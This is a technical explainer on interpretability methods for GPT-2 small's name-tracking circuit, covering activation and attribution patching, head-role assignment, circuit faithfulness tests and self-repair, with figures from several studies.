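| Mary and John … Mary | The right name and its position | The right name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name, but not its position | The right name only |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name is repeated | How the model detects a repeated name |
| Anna and Bob … Carol | Every name | All the components that handle the names |

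They recommend small changes for exploring a model and broader ones for confirming a hypothesis.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of corruption matters in GPT-2 small. They patched one head at a time from clean runs into corrupted runs, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They changed only the corruption and used the logit difference to measure every effect.

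| Names replaced | Heads detected as helpful | Heads detected as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The second "John", by "Mary" | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| "Mary" and the first "John", by random names | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | L10H7, L11H10 |

Only L9H9 appears in both lists of helpful heads. Replacing the second "John" misses two of the three name movers. Replacing the first two names finds all three but misses the heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This makes sense because the corrupted sentence no longer contains "Mary", so restoring a head that steers attention can't give the name movers the right name to copy. Restoring a name mover can still help because its clean output already contains "Mary".

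Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. The name movers normally put more than half of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second name, the heads attended just as strongly to the name that had become the right one. When they added noise instead, attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. The noise had removed information and also disrupted how the name movers work. Restoring the steering heads after adding noise recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 after a swap.

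On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise also produced peaks in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL two to five times higher than swapping the subject did. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peaks. Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps because both prompts then resemble text that could appear in the model's training data, but they do not conclude that the noise results are illusory.

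Results also depend on how the effect of a patch is measured. Under the name swap, Zhang and Nanda found that probability missed the negative name mover L11H10, which the logit difference detected. The corrupted run gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. L11H10's effect was −0.022, short of the detection cutoff of −0.027. Probability also exaggerates effects near the middle of its range. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when a patch changes whether the right answer ranks above its competitors.

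The token position of a patch determines which stage of the computation it affects. In *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small one position at a time. In the early layers, the information about which name is repeated is at the second occurrence of that name, and around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the final token. Patching the final token would therefore have little effect in layer 3 and a large effect in layer 10. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the apparent importance of a position also depends on the measure. After subject swaps, MLP patches at the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

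They also tested the common practice of patching several neighbouring MLP layers at once. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. Layers that depend on one another, like the two heads in the toy case, would produce this pattern. A peak in such an experiment measures the combined effect of the group of layers, not the effect of the layer at its centre.

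The replacement value used in ablation can change which heads look important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one, and tested how well the ranking identified backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resample ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. A ranking based on each head's effect after other heads had been removed scored between 0.941 and 0.974 for every replacement tested. Scores for whole circuits also depend on the replacement value.

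### Attribution patching

Patching every head at every position takes a separate run of the model for each patch. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so a 100-token prompt would need 120,000 runs. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. He estimates that this reduces the computation in this example by a factor of about 30,000.

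A gradient gives the rate at which the measure would change if we nudged each number in an activation. Attribution patching assumes that this rate stays constant over the whole distance between the two runs:

estimated effect = (new activation − current activation) · gradient of the measure

If the two numbers in an activation would change by 2 and −1 and have gradients of 0.5 and 0.2, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Nanda found that this works fairly well for small changes, such as a single head's output, and poorly for the whole residual stream. He recommends it for generating hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means.

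Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways the method misses components that matter. One occurs when an attention weight is close to its maximum. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and its match score for one is 6 higher than for the other, which gives that token an attention weight of 0.998. If the other prompt reduces the gap to 0, the weight falls to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat near 0.998, so the gradient predicts a change of only 0.015 instead of about 0.5. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the computation after them.

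The other failure occurs when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the true effects are 5 and −4.5, the total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −4.95 and the estimated total 0.05, a tenth of the right answer. To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They then run actual activation patching on the highest-ranked components, which removes false positives but cannot recover a component ranked too low.

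Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors across 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. They traced most of the error to nonlinear behaviour in the layers after the patched component. On the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching ranked head L4H11 27th and gave an estimate of its effect that was 4.4 times too small. Actual patching ranked it 7th.

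Their correction adds the next term of the approximation, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes along the way. If δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the measure, then

corrected effect = δ · gradient + ½ δᵀHδ

This moved L4H11 up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also suggest distrusting an estimate when the size of the added term is more than 0.3 times that of the original estimate. For L4H11, the ratio was 1.32. The correction can overshoot when the two runs are far apart. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it increased the error from 22% to 47%, but splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. Zhang and Wang argue that fixes based on a component's local behaviour miss the main source of error, although they left the method of Kramár and colleagues out of their numerical comparison because it works at a different level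 of detail.

The same two researchers and Minxing Zheng propose a method that needs less computation in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). They found that a few components account for most of attribution patching's error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. So they patch a small number of components exactly and use the errors observed there, or on earlier prompts, to adjust the other estimates.

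### Causal head gating

Attribution patching still needs matched prompts, which are hard to write for tasks such as solving mathematics problems. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a screening method that needs only texts for the model to predict. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to make the correct text more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed.

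This raises the gates of helpful heads and lowers those of harmful heads, but a gate near 1 might belong to a head that helps or to one that makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. The push is weak enough that it should barely change the gate of a head with a real effect on the task.

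| Role | Gate when pushed towards 1 (G⁺) | Gate when pushed towards 0 (G⁻) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A head with gates of 0.9 and 0.1 would have an irrelevance score of 0.81. To check the roles, the team switched heads off in order of their scores in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Performance fell when they switched off facilitating heads, rose when they switched off interfering heads and stayed about the same when they switched off irrelevant ones. But closing a gate is a zero ablation, so the scores and this check both share the weakness of that method. A head may count as facilitating because later layers rely on its constant output.

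On syntax questions, 63.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance and 25.6% for facilitation. On mathematics, 52.6% scored as facilitating. But the roles of individual heads varied between fits with different random seeds. For syntax, at most 1.5% of the heads in any model were facilitating in all ten fits, though at least 67.9% were facilitating in one or more. For mathematics, between 18.3% and 38.3% were facilitating in all ten.

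The toy case with two interchangeable heads suggests why. A fit that is pushed to close gates can close either A or B and keep the other, so a single fit could make A look irrelevant when it is only redundant. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that can each perform a task, and they recommend fitting the gates more than once.

They also compared the scores with activation patching results from earlier studies. Heads that patching had identified as carrying information about a task, or as following abstract patterns such as ABA, had higher facilitation scores than other heads. For this comparison, they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, so that a head counted if it belonged to any of the working sets.

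A variant of the method separates parts of a task by fitting gates that preserve one version of the task and destroy another. The team used word tasks, such as turning singulars into plurals, which the model could learn from either ten examples or a written instruction. In one test, they fitted gates on five other tasks to preserve learning from examples and destroy instruction following, then applied the gates to the plural task. Accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The reverse worked less well, as gates meant to preserve instruction following cut its accuracy to 21%.

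Even this variant does not show what any head computes. A facilitating head might copy a name, mark a repeated word or supply a constant that later layers depend on, and its gates could look the same in all three cases.

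## How roles were assigned to heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues explained the name task by working backwards from the model's output. At each stage, they used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the part they had just explained. They then looked at where those heads attend, guessed a role, and tested the guess with a different kind of experiment. In their account of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, middle heads carry this information to the final "to", and late heads copy the other name.

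### Name movers

Patching the direct path to the logits identified three helpful heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) and two harmful ones (L10H7 and L11H10). This does not yet show what role any of them plays, because a head could widen the logit gap between the names by raising "Mary" or by lowering "John".

The three helpful heads attend mainly to the right name, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and their OV matrices copy names. Wang and colleagues compared how much each head attends to a name with how far its output points in the direction that raises that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81, so the heads write more of a name when they attend to it more.

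Of the two harmful heads, the negative name movers, L10H7 turns out to have a wider role outside this task.

A head that copies whatever name it attends to could just as easily copy "John". Something must direct the name movers to "Mary".

### S-inhibition heads

To find it, Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 had the largest effects. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The team called them S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject (S), the person who does the giving. They attend from the final "to" mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

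These heads could be steering the name movers away from the name John, which Wang and colleagues call a token signal, or away from the place where John first appeared, a position signal. Both signals have the same effect in an ordinary prompt. To separate them, the team ran the model on the original prompts but replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts.

| Names in the prompt that supplied the outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" |
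|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Anna and Bob … Bob | Original | Unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Original | Inverted | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | Inverted | Original | −0.99 |
| Bob and Anna … Bob | Inverted | Unrelated | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John", while inverting the token signal alone only halves its preference for "Mary". The results roughly fit a sum of two effects:

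logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · token

Here each signal counts as 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and an unrelated token signal counts as 0. All six measured values are slightly above the formula's predictions, by 0.28 on average, so a small preference for the right name seems to remain regardless of the signals. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the two signals and a linear model of this kind as a test case.

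Wang and colleagues did not determine what the position signal consists of, but they expected it to encode mainly how far apart the two occurrences of "John" are. When they substituted outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two, the logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57, which supports this view. The result rules out a signal based on absolute position, but signals based on several kinds of relative position would pass the same test.

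Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more specific answer using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. They removed one feature at a time from the layer-5 attention output and found three whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated names that had earlier appeared just before or just after the word "and". This suggested that the signal marks which side of "and" the repeated name had been on.

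They tested the idea without using the autoencoder. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from other prompts. One set of prompts had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". Outputs from these prompts preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. Outputs from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The first result counts against the distance hypothesis, since the extra text had changed the distance.

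The four S-inhibition heads may not all write both the position signal and the token signal. *InversionView* (2024) describes a method for generating inputs that produce nearly the same value of a chosen activation. Whatever those inputs have in common is information that the activation contains. For the output of L7H3, the repeated name and the other name first appeared in the same order across the inputs, but the names themselves varied. L7H3 therefore seems to write only the position signal.

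### Heads that detect the repetition

The S-inhibition heads write information about where the first "John" is, but they attend to the second "John", so an earlier head must have moved that information there. Wang and colleagues looked for such heads by patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, and found four. Two attend from the second "John" to the first, and the other two attend to "went", the token after the first "John", as an induction head would. Induction heads depend on previous token heads, so the team patched paths into the induction heads' keys at "went" and found two more heads.

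Wang and colleagues checked all six heads on random-token sequences whose second half repeats the first, to test whether they attend in the same way without names or grammar.

| Role | Heads | Result on random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token head | L0H1, L3H0 | Both are among the three heads that attend most to an earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction head | L5H5, L6H9 | Both are among the five with the highest prefix-matching scores and the 20 that contribute most to predicting the next token |
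| Previous token head | L2H2, L4H11 | They are the two heads that attend most to the preceding token |

To find where the position signal comes from, the team replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs on prompts with an altered position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that fall. The duplicate token and induction heads are therefore the main source of the position signal, but not of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may get the name directly from the residual stream at the second "John", which contains it from the start.

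*InversionView* found that the output of L0H1 contains the repeated name. Since changing the names in this group's outputs had little effect on the answer, the model seems to make little use of that information here.

L5H5 and L6H9 pass the behavioural test for induction heads, but their role in this task differs from the one that gave induction heads their name. An induction head at the second "John" should raise the logit of "went", which doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John five tokens later. The head's output helps because it carries information about where "John" appeared before.

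Three more heads affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, but their labels are less certain. Wang and colleagues call L5H8 and L5H9 fuzzy induction heads. L5H8 attends to "went" more than to any other token except the first in the text, but with a weight below 0.1. L5H9 also attends to tokens before "John". Wang and colleagues call L0H10 a fuzzy duplicate token head because it attends to earlier copies of names but does not stand out on random tokens.

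The classes total 26 heads, including eight backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are removed. The paper's abstract also gives 26, but the abstract in the listing for ICLR, the conference that published the paper, gives 28.

### Checks that Wang and colleagues left out

The evidence is strongest for the name movers, because the team tested both where they attend and what their weights would write. For the duplicate token and induction heads, it relied mostly on attention and patching. Wang and colleagues list the further checks they would have wanted:

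- Test whether the QK matrices of the duplicate token heads match a token with an earlier copy of itself.
- Test whether their OV matrices copy information about position.
- Use the induction heads' weights to confirm that they copy tokens and use the output of the previous token heads as keys.
- Work out how the induction heads' outputs come to serve as a position signal.

They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLPs contribute. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other MLP alone has little effect, but removing all the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. An account of attention heads alone therefore leaves out components the model needs for the task.

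### A prediction from the account

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the right name too should make errors more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the sentence about the gift. As a control, they made John the subject of the added sentence.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Share with the wrong name preferred |
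|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence with the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |
| Extra sentence with the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence did not hurt performance by itself. However, a model that simply discarded every repeated name would have no basis for choosing between the two names and should be wrong about half the time, while GPT-2 small was wrong less than a quarter of the time. The three-step account correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but it does not explain why the model still usually succeeds. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing anything about the heads.

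Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated this remaining success with similar prompts, in which "Mary was happy" comes just before "John gave a drink to". The logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12. They say the model still prefers the right name about 89% of the time, but they infer this from the average logit difference, while Wang and colleagues counted prompts, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

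Nainani and colleagues found the same heads as before when they used path patching on these prompts. The S-inhibition heads now receive information about both repeated names, with opposite effects on the answer. L8H6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". The other three attend more to the second "John", and L7H3 and L7H9 do so strongly, which helps explain why the model usually still avoids "John". The model also does better when the right name comes first. Nainani and colleagues trace this partly to the previous token head L2H2, which attends more strongly to whichever name appears first. They do not explain how the model selects which repeated name to suppress.

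### Repeating the analysis

Other researchers have found similar roles in GPT-2 medium, a larger model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes duplicate token, induction, inhibition and mover heads there. The model's one active negative mover, L19H1, seems to behave differently from those in GPT-2 small. It lowers the repeated name's score directly without interfering with the other movers, so it may help the model choose the right answer.

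The number of heads involved can differ even between models of the same size. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six got between 98.9% and 99.8% of the prompts right. They then replaced the outputs of small sets of heads with those heads' outputs on another prompt and checked whether the model gave that other prompt's answer. They needed three heads to transfer the answer reliably in GPT-2 small, but only two in each of the other five models. With a stricter threshold for success, some of those five also needed three.

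Another way to check the roles is to have someone else assign them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. For each head, the agent could inspect attention maps, apply the logit lens and design its own patching experiments. It worked on components from six published analyses, including 18 of the heads in GPT-2 small's name task, and its descriptions often matched the published ones.

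This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the agent showed signs of having memorized at least one of the analyses. Published roles can also be unreliable. An earlier analysis of the name task in Pythia-160M called L2H6 a previous token head, but Haklay and colleagues found that on 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### Why accuracy is 99% in one study and 80% in another

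Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right if "Mary" scored higher than "John", and GPT-2 small was right on 99.3% of prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on 100,000 newly generated prompts and found 884 errors, an accuracy of 99.1%.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on 300 prompts. They let the model continue each sentence with its most probable tokens and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. If the model gave "the" a probability of 30%, "Mary" 20% and "John" 1%, Wang and colleagues would count a success, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi would count a failure. The two figures therefore measure different things, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their result as within the range that Wang and colleagues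 reported.

The prompts differed too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used eight objects, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of the others. Those 42 make up most of the 61 failures. Wang and colleagues' templates introduce the object with "a", so "keys" would not fit them. Any word other than the right name counts as a failure, so the failures with "the keys" do not show that the model confused the two people. It may have continued with a word like "the", as in "gave the keys to the owner".

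Moghadasi and Ghaderi investigated whether the model's activations reveal why it fails. They used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream entering layer 8, and compared each feature's average activation on failures and successes. Feature 17,491 differed most, by 2.93 standard deviations, and was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Its automatically generated label is "cryptographic keys". These results suggest, but do not establish, that the model represented the household keys as encryption keys and that this disrupted its handling of the names.

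Three checks counted against that explanation:

- They removed the feature from the residual stream on the 45 prompts with "the keys". Accuracy should have risen if the feature caused the failures, but it went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict failures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.927 with the top 100 features and 0.929 with the unprocessed residual stream, so the features added no predictive power.
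- They generated the prompts with five different random seeds. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 came out on top only once.

The effect of "the keys" on this accuracy score is robust, but there is no good evidence that feature 17,491 causes it. Removing one feature at one layer doesn't rule out a cause in an earlier layer or in several features together.

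There is better evidence that the object affects the choice between the two names. Zhang and colleagues studied 137 prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name. They used a reduced version of the model, containing Wang and colleagues' heads and some others, that made the same 137 errors. They replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would have read from "snack". This corrected 107 of the errors. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The S-inhibition heads' output therefore depends on the object as well as on the repeated name, although Zhang and colleagues could not tell which property of the object matters.

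## Whether a set of heads accounts for a behaviour

Assigning roles to 26 heads does not show that those heads explain how GPT-2 small does the name task, because other heads might also contribute and some of the 26 might not. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the heads together as a circuit, a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a given behaviour.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

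To run the circuit on its own, they mean-ablated every head outside it, and also the circuit's own heads at token positions where the account gives them no role. The MLPs ran as usual. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. C − K is the circuit without some group of heads K. The team set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone should perform like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
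- Completeness: circuit and model should still agree after the same heads are gone from both. For every group K within the circuit, |F(C − K) − F(M − K)| should be small.
- Minimality: every head in the circuit should matter. For each head v, there should be some group K for which |F(C − K − v) − F(C − K)| is large.

In the faithfulness test, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it reached 3.10, or 87% of the model's. The paper's minimality results imply a lower figure of 74%, since they put the intact circuit's logit difference at 2.62.

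Completeness matters because of cases like the model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, but if we remove that head from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still produces the behaviour.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. When they removed ten random groups, and then each class of heads in turn, the circuit and the model stayed close. They then built groups one head at a time, looking for removals that would make the two differ, and found groups that produced differences of up to 3.09, almost all of the original 3.56. One of these groups consisted of two name movers, an induction head, a fuzzy induction head and a previous token head. Such groups mix several roles, so they do not show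 what the circuit is missing.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, with scores from 0.04 for two of the backup name movers to 1.30 for the duplicate token head L0H1. But the test is lenient, because the researchers could choose a different group K for each head and counted a change in either direction. L9H6 passed because removing it, with the other two name movers already removed, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

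### Why a smaller circuit scored better

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative name movers, the backup name movers and the three "fuzzy" heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

The simpler circuit can do better because the effects of its omissions cancel. Removing both negative name movers from the full circuit raised its logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07. Removing the fuzzy induction head L5H9 as well lowered it to 3.33. Because faithfulness compares only the total logit differences, a circuit that lacks heads of both kinds can score well without containing the parts that produce the total.

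The simpler circuit lacks the backup heads, which supply the right name when we remove the name movers from the whole model. In the completeness test, its logit difference fell far below the model's when the team removed random groups of heads or whole classes. But under the step-by-step search, the full circuit did about as badly as the simpler one. The full circuit is more complete under the removals a researcher would think to try, but neither circuit is complete in the strict sense.

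### Backup name movers

The team discovered the backup heads while checking whether it had missed any name movers. It expected the model to fail when it ablated all three known name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

To find out why, the researchers repeated their path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had barely raised the logit difference before were now the main contributors. The negative name mover L11H10 lowered it less than before, and L10H7 now raised it. The researchers then picked the eight heads that had no role yet and whose direct effect exceeded 2%, a cutoff they called arbitrary.

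These eight backup name movers do not all work the same way. Four of them (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) closely resemble name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 attends more to the first "John" and copies that, and L9H7 attends to the second "John". The term "backup name mover" therefore describes only how these heads' effects change after name movers are removed.

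McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, measured how much each later head contributed to the recovery. If a head adds x to the logit difference in the intact model and y after the removal of the name movers, its share is

share = (y − x) / (the sum of y − x over all later components)

By this measure, a head that goes from −2 to −0.5 counts as much towards the recovery as one that goes from 0 to 1.5. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the recovery. They suppress names that earlier heads have already predicted, so when the name movers write nothing, there is less to suppress. This large part of the recovery therefore came from heads opposing the answer less, which didn't require any head to take over the name movers' job. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to the name because of the name movers' output, and without that output they attend to it more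 and copy it.

### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for the removal of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours models that can work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

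"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. It compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the top token with its total effect. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

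Two responses explained this. In the examples shown, another attention layer downstream increased its contribution, a response named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

McGrath and colleagues use a small formula to show why an ablation cannot distinguish these responses. Let a component write x, which normally equals the input u, and let a later part add f:

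output = x + f

If f is always −x, the later part cancels whatever the component writes, and the output is always 0. If f is 0 while x is intact but becomes u when x is missing, the later part is a backup, and the output is always u. Setting x to 0 changes nothing in either case, so it can't distinguish a component that never affects the output from one that supplies all of it when intact.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single heads and on ordinary text. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. The amount varied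 widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair involves no head or MLP at all. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens it, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream is scaled up:

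change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rescaling should matter less for the logit difference, which is usually smaller than a single logit. For a logit difference of 3.56, 2% is only 0.07.

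They also traced some of the repair to individual MLP neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

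*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to write a vector that partly cancelled the previous layer's, even when nothing was ablated. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When one layer's output was made stronger or weaker, the next layer's correction changed to match. In such models, ablating a layer should also remove the correction it would have triggered, so some apparent self-repair may just be the loss of that ordinary correction. This cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern.

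### From "no damage" to "no role"

A harmless ablation is evidence only that, on these inputs, the model can produce the behaviour without the component if the rest of the model is free to change in response. Researchers once took it as evidence that the component did nothing. That may be true, but self-repair could also explain the result. A backup may have replaced the component, a component that opposed it may have stopped contributing, or the normalisation may have scaled up what was left.

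Rushing and Nanda think repair poses a limited danger to circuit research because it is usually partial, and because a few components matter so much more than the others that even a large underestimate would seldom hide them. That is reasonable for single heads on ordinary text, but less reassuring for the name task, where removing the three heads with the largest positive direct effects lowered performance by only 5%. They accept that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, and that a cutoff may misclassify borderline components.

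To account for compensation by other components, researchers can measure more than the total effect of an ablation. They can calculate what a component writes in the intact run, hold later components and the normalisation fixed while they ablate it, or remove suspected backups along with it. Direct effects can also mislead, because a later MLP may erase what a head writes. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether to attribute an answer to the layer that produces it in the intact model or to the parts that would have compensated.

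### How the test changes the score

The choice of ablation also affects faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the name circuit, varying one choice at a time.

One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a head's output for every later component, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one. Wang and colleagues' account specifies which heads feed which, but they tested it by ablating nodes, so information could still pass between heads in the circuit by routes that the account leaves out.

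| Change to the test | Effect on the name circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower (clearly so only for nodes) |
| Ignore the token positions in the account | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Test "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |
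| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Substantially higher |

The version of the test closest to the published account ablates edges and treats each token position separately. Its median score was well over 100%, compared with 87% in the original test. A score above 100%, like a recovery score above 1, probably means that some of the parts left out suppress the answer.

The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method.

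Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual prompts. It is a better sign when a circuit gets the same prompts wrong as the model, as the reduced model of Zhang, Geng and colleagues did with GPT-2 small's 137 errors.

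The choice of replacement value can drastically change a circuit's measured accuracy. Another published circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced the activations outside this circuit with those from a prompt about another athlete, its accuracy was 0%, compared with 33% for guessing. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement activations pushed the model towards a wrong answer. This doesn't refute the original researchers, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport and had not tried to find the full circuit.

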